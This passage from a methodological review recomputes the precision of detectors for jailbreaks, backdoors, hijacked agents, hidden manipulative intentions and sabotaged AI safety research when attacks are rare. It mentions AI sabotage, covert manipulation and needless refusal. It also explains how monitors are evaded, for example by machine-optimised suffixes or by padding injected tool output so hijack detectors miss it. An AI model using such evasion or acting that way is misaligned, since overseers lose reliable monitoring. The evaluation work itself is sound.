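Setting the thresholds on real-user prompts instead brought the FPR back near 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. These are the results on Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector | FPR, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
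| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

MTK caught 96.5% of attacks at a threshold that gave an FPR of nearly 24% on real-user prompts, not the 5% measured on curated prompts. Recalibration cut GradSafe's detection from about 75% to 35% on Mistral and 41% on Vicuna. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, whose FPR on ToxicChat had been below the target. Recalibration lowered its threshold, so detection rose, but only from 3.7% to 9.4%.

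If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, MTK's precision on Llama-2 would be only about 0.4% with the Dolly threshold and 1% with the ToxicChat threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a target FPR of 1%, MTK caught 12.5% of attacks on Llama-2 at a measured FPR of 1.4%, which would also give a precision of about 1% at that base rate. The measured FPR reflects seven false alarms in 500 test prompts, so its exact confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.9%. At the 1% target, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

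### High AUROC and low detection within an attack family

The detectors miss some families almost entirely, but this is not visible in the averages. The last column of the table below shows what the earlier bell-curve model would predict from the AUROC and the measured FPR.

| MTK, ToxicChat threshold | AUROC | Measured TPR | Predicted TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA on Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 55% |
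| Zulu on Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% | 59% |
| AutoDAN on Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% | 64% |
| Zulu on Vicuna | 0.866 | 10.8% | 44% |
| SAA on Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 73% |

SAA adds a machine-optimised suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, most SAA prompts score just below the threshold but above the great majority of clean prompts. Lowering the threshold enough to add 11 false alarms among the 500 clean prompts raises the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% and SAA detection from 11.4% to 100%. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing these results could report almost any TPR for SAA.

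The 500 SAA prompts are also related cases, because they share a single underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. To check that the result didn't depend on that request, Tehabsim and colleagues built a new set of 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. With the suffixes removed, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3.

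The problem extends beyond MTK. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20%.

### The effect of the reference data

MTK scores each prompt against a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew this bank at random but kept the same test prompts, MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The AUROC averaged over all families varied much less across the random runs of the released set-up.

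Redrawing doesn't show which feature of the bank matters, so they also replaced a quarter of the malicious reference prompts (200) with prompts built like SAA attacks. They reset the threshold each time to keep the target at 5%. The table gives the average over three banks.

| Model | SAA detection, before → after | Other eleven families, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
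| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |
| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |

Replacing the same prompts with ordinary malicious ones didn't raise SAA detection on any model, so the SAA-like prompts caused the gains. On three models, the detector got much better at catching one attack and somewhat worse at catching the others, and on Mistral it got worse at catching all of them.

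The released version of MTK uses one fixed random seed per model, and that seed determines the bank and the sampled attacks, among other things. Compared with about 50 other seeds, the released seed had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2, so a user who draws a new bank should expect somewhat worse results. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about how the developers chose these seeds.

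Their study has limits. The attackers used published jailbreaks and didn't adapt to the detector, some of the detectors tested were adapted versions, and an automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts as benign. The study doesn't show that every detector's threshold will fail by a factor of two to five, but similar failures turn up elsewhere, including in Abbasi and colleagues' tests on agents with unfamiliar tools.

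*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a technique in which a small model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each piece. A low acceptance rate suggests that a trigger has changed the main model's behaviour. On clean prompts, however, the average acceptance rate varies from about 0.83 for school mathematics problems to 0.68 for news summaries. Triggered prompts average far below both, so the acceptance rate still helps separate them from clean prompts, with an AUROC of 0.874 even on the summaries. But a threshold that suits the mathematics problems may flag many harmless summaries.

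### What a clean sample from the intended setting guarantees

The best protection is to sample clean cases from where the detector will run. If a team draws 3,000 clean sessions at random from its own traffic, and a detector with a fixed threshold flags none of them, the 0.1% bound applies to that traffic. The bound holds however unusual the traffic is and whatever mix of cases it contains, as long as the sampled sessions are independent.

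The bound applies to the average FPR across all sessions, so the FPR for one group can be much higher. If one small department produces 0.05% of the sessions, the detector could flag every one of them and still have an overall FPR below 0.1%. A random sample of 3,000 sessions has a 22% chance of including none from that department.

The bound also holds only for the traffic at the time of sampling. A new tool, a new group of users or a model update can change the scores of clean cases, and then the team needs a new sample. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between their two sets of real-user prompts than from Dolly to either set. The transfer was still imperfect, so real traffic from one service can't fully substitute for real traffic from another.

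A clean sample can't show how many attacks the detector misses, and real traffic may not be entirely clean. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, 3,000 unlabelled sessions will include about three hijacks. Suppose the team assumes all 3,000 are clean and, aiming for an FPR of 0.1%, sets the threshold so that only the top three exceed it. Those three may be the hijacks, in which case the threshold is too high and the detector may miss the next attack of the same kind. The team has to examine the highest-scoring sessions by hand before using the sample to set a threshold.

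## Evaluation errors found in published machine-learning security papers

To find how often published security papers contain errors like these, Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common "pitfalls" in the use of machine learning. The papers covered subjects from malware to online scams. They date from between 2011 and 2020, according to *Taking the Red Pill* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2023), a short summary of the study.

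Two reviewers read each paper separately, then compared their verdicts with a third present who could settle disputes. When they were unsure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. They revised their criteria twice, and each time rechecked the papers they had already finished. The reviewers mostly agreed even before they compared verdicts (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

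Their chart of results gives these counts for the six pitfalls that bear most on rare events:

| Pitfall | At least partly present | Fully present, not discussed | Unclear from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias: the data don't represent the real problem | 27 (90%) | 18 | 0 |
| Data snooping: training uses information unavailable in practice | 22 (73%) | 17 | 4 |
| Tests only in a laboratory | 19 (63%) | 14 | 0 |
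| Unsuitable performance measures | 16 (53%) | 10 | 0 |
| Base-rate fallacy | 12 (40%) | 3 | 2 |
| Thresholds or other settings chosen on the test data | 5 (17%) | 3 | 16 |

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the paper, lists the base-rate fallacy as "10% present". This figure is easy to misquote because it counts only the three papers with the worst verdict. Including the papers that committed the fallacy in part, or acknowledged it, raises the share to 40%.

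Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. That includes work by members of the same team, whose *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) was written to expose evaluation errors in malware detection. But the sample is small, and the team picked it by judgement from papers that used machine learning prominently. Even if the sample had been random, 12 papers out of 30 would give a 95% interval of about 23% to 59%.

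Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 135 they contacted, 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers, and 69% said the same of unsuitable measures. Only 46% thought the fallacy easy to avoid, compared with 62% for unsuitable measures. Avoiding the fallacy takes one line of arithmetic, but it requires a base rate, which researchers often don't have. People who answer such a survey may be more worried about the problem than their colleagues.

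### Unsuitable measures and the base-rate fallacy

A performance measure is unsuitable if it does not account for the conditions of use, such as the rarity of attacks or the need for few false alarms. Researchers who choose suitable measures can still commit the base-rate fallacy if they overlook the rarity of attacks when interpreting their results.

Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, used where there are 100 clean cases for every attack. It raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Reporting only its accuracy, 99%, would be an unsuitable choice of measure, while reporting both rates correctly and then claiming that nearly all its alarms would be real would be an example of the base-rate fallacy.

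Readers can correct the base-rate fallacy themselves, because they can compute precision at any base rate from the true-positive and false-positive rates. They often can't do this when a paper reports only accuracy or AUROC, so the 16 papers with unsuitable measures are probably the more serious finding. According to the chart, none of the 16 discussed the problem.

The example is less serious than it first looks, though, because half of the detector's alarms are true, which is about the lowest share that Axelsson thought a security officer would tolerate. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on the study, Biggio (2024) writes that very rare attacks typically make even extremely low FPRs unacceptable in many security applications. That is often true, but it depends on how many cases the detector examines and how much harm a missed attack does.

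### Sampling bias in the Android experiment

The other pitfalls make the base-rate problem worse because they distort the TPR and FPR. If those rates are wrong, the precision calculated from them will be wrong even with a realistic base rate.

A good example is Arp and colleagues' Android experiment, which combined harmless apps from Google's store with malware from either Chinese markets or the same store. The results given earlier were for the DREBIN detector, but the team also tested another, OPSEQS. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and the final one assumes that one app in 1,000 is malicious.

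| Detector and source of malware | Accuracy | Recall | Precision in the test | Implied FPR | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Chinese markets | 99.4% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 0.32% | 23% |
| DREBIN, Google's store | 98.0% | 84.6% | 93.0% | 0.64% | 12% |
| OPSEQS, Chinese markets | 97.2% | 88.3% | 82.2% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| OPSEQS, Google's store | 94.8% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

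Accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, while recall fell by 12 points for DREBIN and 15 for OPSEQS. (The paper's own table gives these drops as 12.2% and 16.9%, which are shares of the original recall.)

The mixed collection was easier because the detectors could partly identify where an app came from. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless. That clue is useless when all the apps come from the same store. Without it, DREBIN missed more malware and raised twice as many false alarms on the same 10,000 harmless apps. If one app in 1,000 is malicious, the mixed collection therefore roughly doubles DREBIN's apparent precision, whereas the difference on the test set is only four percentage points.

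### Tuned thresholds and laboratory tests

A researcher who chooses the threshold from the test set's ROC curve gets an FPR that may not hold on other data. Arp and colleagues warn that an intrusion detector may not reach the same operating point on real traffic, which is more varied. They found settings chosen on the test data in only five of the papers they reviewed, but another 16, more than half of the total, did not describe the tuning clearly enough to rule this out.

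Understating a detector's FPR has little effect on its calculated precision when the test set is balanced. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and a reported FPR of 1%, but its true FPR is 3%. With equal numbers of attacks and clean cases, correcting the FPR lowers precision from 99% to 97%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the same correction lowers precision from 8% to 3%, and the team has three times as many false alarms to check as expected.

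Laboratory tests can also make a detector look better than it is because the attack is too obvious. Arp and colleagues examined a recording of network traffic made to test a detector called Kitsune. It covers 119 minutes on one Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine other connected devices that might be found in a home. After 74 minutes, malware called Mirai starts to spread, traffic changes sharply, and all the harmless activity appears to stop.

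Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to a collection of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts the packets in a ten-second window and flags them if the count is outside the usual range for clean traffic.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

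This result does not show that counting packets is a good way to find intrusions. Arp and colleagues note that an attack would probably make up a tiny share of the packets in real traffic, so it might barely change the count. A large download, however, could well set off an alarm. The zero false alarms are also weak evidence, because the clean packets are closely related cases that all came from a single network over little more than an hour.

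### Vulnerability detection

Software that looks for security flaws in source code has the same problem. VulDeePecker is a neural network that classifies short pieces of code as vulnerable or not. Arp and colleagues tested it on a public collection of 39,757 pieces, 26% of them vulnerable. They compared it with two simpler alternatives: a linear classifier that counts short sequences of symbols, and an ensemble of standard models that the program AutoSklearn assembled.

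| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 2.9% FPR | Precision at 26% vulnerable | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 0.984 | 81.8% | 91% | 2.7% |
| Linear classifier | 0.986 | 96.3% | 92% | 3.2% |
| AutoSklearn | 0.982 | 89.4% | 92% | 3.0% |

The precision figures are calculated from the published rates and an assumed base rate of one in 1,000. The three AUROCs differ by at most 0.004, but VulDeePecker misses 18.2% of the flaws, about five times as many as the linear classifier, which misses 3.7%. AutoSklearn has the lowest AUROC but detects more of the flaws than VulDeePecker.

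However, the choice of detector makes little difference to precision. In 100,000 pieces of code with 100 flaws, VulDeePecker would find about 82 and the linear classifier about 96, and each would also raise roughly 2,900 false alarms. A developer would have to read around 30 harmless pieces for every real flaw, and only a much lower FPR would substantially reduce that number.

Even these rates may not carry over to other code. VulDeePecker relied heavily on brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers, many of which stand for buffer sizes. Some sizes occurred almost entirely in one class. For example, 115 of the 116 pieces of code with a buffer of size 32 were not vulnerable. Arp and colleagues concluded that the network uses quirks of the dataset as shortcuts, so its FPR could be quite different on a real project without those quirks.

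### The share of malware in the test set

Pendlebury and colleagues argued that two biases had inflated published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. Temporal bias occurs when a detector trains on apps newer than those it is tested on, and what they call spatial bias occurs when the data contain an unrealistic proportion of malware.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained on the first year and tested on the other four. They report that bias can cause the performance of well-known Android detectors to fall by up to 50% in practice. That figure reflects the passage of time as well as the malware share.

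The effect of the share alone is easy to calculate if the detector stays fixed. The estimates that Kan and colleagues collected put malware at about 6% of Android apps (from a security company), 8% (from a measurement study), 6–10% (from Google) and 16.3% (from AndroZoo, the archive that supplied their apps). Take OPSEQS with the TPR and FPR it had when all the apps came from Google's store:

| Share of malware in the test | Precision | F1 |
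|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.83 |
| 16.3% | 83% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.73 |
| 6% | 61% | 0.67 |

The same detector's F1 is ten points higher on a balanced test set than at 10% malware. But its F1 also varies by 11 points across the range of published estimates of malware's share, so a paper could choose a defensible share and still get a flattering score. Kan and colleagues chose 10% as a rough average and tell other researchers not to treat it as a universal benchmark. Malware isn't rare in some settings, and they cite work in which most of the web addresses behind software downloads were malicious.

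They also say that the biases they describe, unlike the base-rate fallacy, give misleading results whatever measures a paper uses. This is too strong for the share of malware in the test set, because changing that share alone doesn't affect the expected TPR, FPR or AUROC. Changing the share in the training set can affect these measures, because it changes the detector. A detector trained on 50% malware will probably flag more apps than one trained on 10%.

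Kan and colleagues may have introduced a bias of their own by excluding apps with uncertain labels. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 9% of the archive, because these could disadvantage detectors built around a different cut-off. But *Dos and Don'ts*, which shares several authors with TESSERACT, warns against removing cases with uncertain labels from a test set. A detector in use will encounter such apps, and the harmless ones among them are likely to cause more than their share of false alarms.

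### The advice on precision and MCC

Arp and colleagues recommend precision, recall and precision–recall curves for detecting rare attacks, because these take class imbalance into account. They illustrate this with artificial data in which the classes have a ratio of 1:100. The ROC curve looks excellent and the precision–recall curve looks poor. They write that only the precision–recall curve conveys the true performance, but it does so only because they gave the data a realistic class ratio.

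"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" says that precision and recall can mislead when a test set contains too many attacks, and that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more suitable. (Strictly, the share of attacks affects only precision, not recall.) The paper cites its own case studies in support, and reports MCC in the Android experiment. But that experiment can't show whether MCC copes with an inflated share of attacks, since both collections had ten harmless apps for each malicious one. DREBIN's MCC fell from 0.963 to 0.876 because the detector did worse, and its F1 fell by almost the same amount, from 0.970 to 0.886.

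A proper check keeps the detector the same and changes the ratio. With DREBIN's rates from the second collection, the results are:

| Share of malware | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 11, as in the experiment | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

MCC changes less than precision does, and it is slightly lower on the balanced set than at one in 11, so it gives a little protection against a test set with too many attacks. But DREBIN's MCC still falls from 0.88 to 0.31 when one app in 1,000 is malicious, and users can't work out from MCC alone how many alarms to expect. A better remedy is to compute precision at the base rate that users are likely to face.

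The rest of their advice is sounder. They suggest plotting ROC curves only up to FPRs that users could accept, computing AUROC over that range, and discussing false positives in relation to the number of clean cases. When nobody can sample directly from the true data distribution, they recommend constructing several estimates of it and analysing each one separately. For the base rate, this would mean reporting precision at several plausible values.

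### Reviews since 2025

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 still find many of the same problems. They cover different fields and use different criteria, so they can't show whether the problems have become more or less common since Arp and colleagues' sample.

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviewed 151 works and judged that accuracy and F1 dominate machine-learning research, though this is his reading of a selected set of works, not a count. He also found that careful studies of intrusion detectors disagree about which algorithm is best. One study puts random forests first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural network. Another puts deep feed-forward networks first, and a third puts recurrent networks first. Le thinks differences in how the studies ran their tests explain this disagreement better than differences between the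 algorithms. Accuracy makes such comparisons especially hard to interpret when attacks are rare.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviews research on the security of language models, criticizing its evaluations and offering guidelines. It reports pitfalls only in aggregate, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so readers cannot look up whether a particular detector's evaluation is affected.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence for AI models that use outside tools through a common standard, and compares six published systems. Three report a usable false-positive rate (FPR), one gives figures from its attack test instead, and two give none. The three usable rates are hard to compare because one depends on the threshold, another on the underlying model and the third on which protections are switched on.

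MCP-Guard, one of the two systems without a reported FPR, has a main detector with a reported accuracy of 96.01% on a balanced set of 5,258 examples. If exactly half were attacks, the share of attacks missed and the share of clean cases flagged add up to 7.98%, so the FPR could be anywhere from zero to 7.98%. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 100%, so readers can't use the published accuracy to estimate how many alarms would be false.

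Many conferences now run artifact evaluation, in which reviewers rerun a paper's code to see whether they get the same results. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) points out that this often misses flaws in the method, including unrealistically high attack rates in the test data. If half the test cases are attacks, rerunning the code reproduces the inflated precision. The study explores supplementing these reruns with language models that search papers for signs of such flaws.

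## Detectors of hijacked agents and hidden behaviour, recomputed at low base rates

Detectors of misbehaving AI systems are newer than most of the work Arp and colleagues reviewed, but researchers still usually test them on sets full of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of detectors that read the records of agents' tool calls. Where a test set mixed both classes, between 16.5% and 86.3% of its cases were attacks or other anomalies. Only four of the eleven evaluations reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC, and none varied the share of attacks. (This wasn't a systematic review, and the targeted searches behind it may have missed some detectors.)

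Precision figures from test sets with such different attack shares aren't comparable. A detector with a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 19% would have a precision of about 44% at the lowest share and 96% at the highest.

### A hijack detector at a 2% attack rate

Those two rates come from a logistic regression detector that Abbasi and colleagues built and tested on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions written by a language model. The detector uses how often the agent called each tool, plus ten simple features such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs, but not the text itself. They compared it with a version that uses only the ten features, and with a small neural network that also uses the order of the calls. They set each threshold to catch 80% of hijacked sessions in the training data.

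The test set had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 clean ones. The precision figures for the test set and for a 0.1% attack rate are calculated from the published rates, except the second detector's 0.4%, which Abbasi and colleagues report.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 74% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
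| Features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% | 1.5% |

At a 2% attack rate, the second detector would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and about 15 of them would be true. A reader who saw only its AUROC of 0.879 or its 80% precision in the test would probably not expect so many false alerts.

The 7.6% applies only to a threshold that catches 80% of hijacks, though, which is a demanding target. The same detector's average precision, weighted to a 2% base rate as Siblini and colleagues proposed, is 0.232, so higher thresholds give better precision but catch fewer hijacks. Weighted average precision can also rank detectors in the opposite order to AUROC. On these sessions, a language-model monitor described below had a higher AUROC than the ten-feature detector (0.856 against 0.830) but a lower weighted average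 precision at a 2% base rate (0.089 against 0.152).

### Hard negatives and the negative mix

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes three kinds of clean session, meaning sessions without a successful hijack. Most are ordinary. In a failed attack, the agent reads an injected instruction and refuses to follow it. A hard negative contains legitimate content that resembles an attack, such as a genuine request to send files to a new address. These cases are hard for other systems too, and the language model used to screen the paper's own data misclassified them.

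Abbasi and colleagues' second detector flags hard negatives more than three times as often as ordinary sessions. Its precision therefore depends heavily on which clean sessions it meets, even at a fixed attack rate of 2%:

| Clean sessions | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| The test mix, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

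Abbasi and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of the mix of negatives when they conclude that precision depends on it as much as on the base rate. Going from only hard negatives to only ordinary sessions has the same effect as raising the base rate from 1% to about 3.2% with the test mix. Over the full range of base rates they consider, from 1% to 10%, precision rises about eightfold, from 3.9% to 31%. But a threefold change from something that many papers don't report is still large. Both ends of the table are artificial. In real traffic, hard negatives probably make up well under 27% of clean sessions, which would put precision closer to 11.7%, but real hard negatives may be harder than those a language model invents.

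The detector flags 21.8% of failed attacks, and whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the analyst wants. Someone looking for sessions to undo would call them false, but someone trying to find and block the web page that carried the instruction might find them useful. If 2% of sessions contain a successful hijack, 10% contain a failed attack, and the rest follow the test mix, about 7% of flags would point to a successful hijack and 18% to any attack, successful or failed. Abbasi and colleagues scored failed attacks separately, so readers can decide how to count them.

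The mix of attacks also changes the TPR. On Pinjari and Saint-Germain's benchmark, a simple classifier caught 88.0% of full hijacks, in which every step after the injection serves the attacker. It caught only 8.2% of partial hijacks, in which the agent takes one or two such steps and then returns to the user's task. If attackers switched from full hijacks to partial ones, the TPR would fall by a factor of about eleven with no change in the FPR. If most flags were already false, precision would fall by nearly the same factor.

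### Near-perfect scores that came from the benchmark

One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the whole session, including the injected text. It seemed to solve the problem on AgentDrift, where it had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 clean sessions. This gives the lower bound mentioned earlier, 77% precision at a 2% attack rate.

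They then ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real language models doing tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Its AUROC there was 0.520, about the same as guessing. Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as badly, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The detector based on features and tool counts flagged 22.4% of clean AgentDojo sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so a flag barely changed the odds of a hijack.

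The word-based detector had mostly learned to recognise the templates used to make AgentDrift. Each category of session came from its own template, which left traces in the wording. For example, "2026" occurs in 74.2% of the ordinary training sessions, 4.6% of the hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Removing all digits, or hiding names, barely changed the AUROC, because many other words also distinguished the categories.

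AgentDojo also has shortcuts. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of its clean ones, so a rule that only searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of sessions where the attack failed, so the rule mostly detects attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. An attacker who used different words would evade it.

Recomputing precision at a lower base rate can't reveal any of this. The 77% bound is correct for sessions like those in AgentDrift but not useful for sessions from another source, because neither the TPR nor the FPR carries over.

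Some cues are also easy for attackers to change. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have shorter tool outputs, and the detectors learned this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected output of each hijacked session, the TPR of the detector with features and tool counts fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the neural network's fell to zero. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

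Clean sessions can change without an attack, for instance when a company gives its agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from the detectors. With every name hidden, the FPR rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the neural network. At a 2% attack rate, precision could then be no higher than about 3% for either detector, even if it caught every hijack. When Abbasi and colleagues hid a random fifth of the tool names while training the neural network, its FPR stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid later.

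*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates detectors that look for injected instructions in tool outputs and reports that the output's format alone changes their FPRs. False positives on ordinary prose did not predict false positives on tool outputs. The paper recommends measuring the FPR on the agent's own tool outputs and converting it into the number of tasks that the detector would block.

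### A released monitor

AlignmentCheck, the only detector that transferred, was trained on neither benchmark. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that Meta released. It shows a language model what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves an aim that didn't come from the user. The model never sees the tools' outputs, so it can't simply recognise attack phrases in them. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and used its released rule, which flags a session if any step looks suspicious.

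| Model and benchmark | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, the monitor's AUROC is almost the same with Claude and Llama, but it raises less than a quarter as many false alarms with Claude. On AgentDrift, it raises more with Claude. So a team couldn't choose between the models from one benchmark, let alone from AUROC.

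Many of the false alarms probably occur because a single suspicious step flags the whole session. AgentDrift sessions average 5.7 steps. If errors on different steps were independent, a per-step FPR of about 4% would produce Llama's per-session FPR of 22.1%.

The highest precision in the table, 32.0%, is also the least certain. AgentDojo supplied only 392 clean sessions, of which Claude wrongly flagged about 15. The 95% interval runs from 20.3% to 59.1%, so most alerts could be true. Abbasi and colleagues had predicted that the upper limit would be below 50% for both benchmarks, and they report that this prediction failed for Claude. They also note that Meta evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, which may make the results there too optimistic.

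Abbasi and colleagues' other findings have similar limits. They built the trained detectors themselves, one of them from a published design, so the results don't show that the published detectors in the eleven evaluations would fail. They tested transfer in one direction between one pair of benchmarks, and no attacker adapted to the detectors. Because the benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

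### Language-model judges of hidden intentions

A model may also misbehave in what it tells people. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) study "hidden intentions", covert agendas in a model's answers that could steer users' beliefs or actions. They define ten categories, including undisclosed product promotion, false claims of expertise, emotional manipulation and needless refusal to discuss a subject.

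Two small language models were instructed to misbehave on certain subjects and act normally on others, so that the correct label for each answer was known. For needless refusal, one version of the model refused questions about pizza and another refused questions about plants. Other language models then judged 400 answers for each category, about half of them with the hidden intention.

GPT-4.1 caught 99% of needless refusals, with an FPR of 24%, when its prompt described exactly that behaviour. Its precision was 82% on the roughly balanced test set. The same two rates give a precision of 18% at a base rate of 5%, and 4% at a base rate of 1%. Srivastav and colleagues plot this fall for each judge and category, and conclude that precision collapses unless the FPR is extremely small.

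The labels are also imperfect, which matters when the FPR needs to be that small. Three people checked 40 answers in each category without seeing the labels. For needless refusal, the majority verdict matched the label on only 35 of the 40. Some of GPT-4.1's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct, and a test with labels like these could not establish an FPR of 0.1%.

GPT-4.1 made no errors in detecting false claims of consensus, such as "most people think", so its calculated precision is 100% at every base rate. But the test had only about 200 clean answers in this category, and the 95% upper bound on the FPR is 1.5%. With an FPR that high, precision would be about 40% at a base rate of 1% and 6% at 0.1%.

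An auditor usually won't know which kind of manipulation to look for, so Srivastav and colleagues also tested a generic prompt that names no category and a prompt that defines all ten. The next table gives averages over the categories. F1 is the published value from the balanced test, and precision is calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge and prompt | TPR | FPR | F1, balanced test | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
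|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, generic | 80% | 19% | 0.77 | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, all ten | 91% | 29% | 0.83 | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, generic | 73% | 10% | 0.75 | 28% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, all ten | 82% | 21% | 0.78 | 17% | 4% |
| o3, generic | 48% | 3.5% | 0.57 | 42% | 12% |
| o3, all ten | 67% | 13% | 0.71 | 22% | 5% |

Srivastav and colleagues write that giving the judge all ten definitions improves detection, and F1 does rise for all three judges on a balanced test. But the FPR rises proportionally more than the TPR, so precision falls for all three when hidden intentions are rare.

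They also use GPT-5.4 as evidence that more capable models don't help, because its F1 with the generic prompt is slightly below GPT-4.1's. At a base rate of 1%, though, GPT-5.4's precision is about 7%, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1, and its F1 would also be higher. With the generic prompt, o3 has the lowest F1 in the table but the highest precision at both low base rates. It misses more than half of the hidden intentions, which may be unacceptable, but an auditor who can only check a few flags might still prefer it. The main conclusion stands, because far more than half of every judge's flags would be false at 1%, but the claim that newer models bring no improvement depends on the balanced test.

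Some of these false alarms may again be real detections, because an answer that counts as clean in one category may show a behaviour from another, as Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge. In the political category, GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the supposedly clean answers when given all ten definitions and 25% when given the generic prompt, but we can't tell from the published rates how many of those flags were reasonable. Deciding which answers are clean is harder in real use, because helpful persuasion and covert manipulation can look alike and people may disagree.

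### Human auditors of research transcripts

The same arithmetic has been applied to people acting as detectors. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested whether anyone would notice an AI system sabotaging safety research. A human researcher played the part of the AI, first carrying out ten research projects honestly and then producing twelve sabotaged versions designed to reach the wrong conclusion, for example by leaving out the one condition in which an attack worked.

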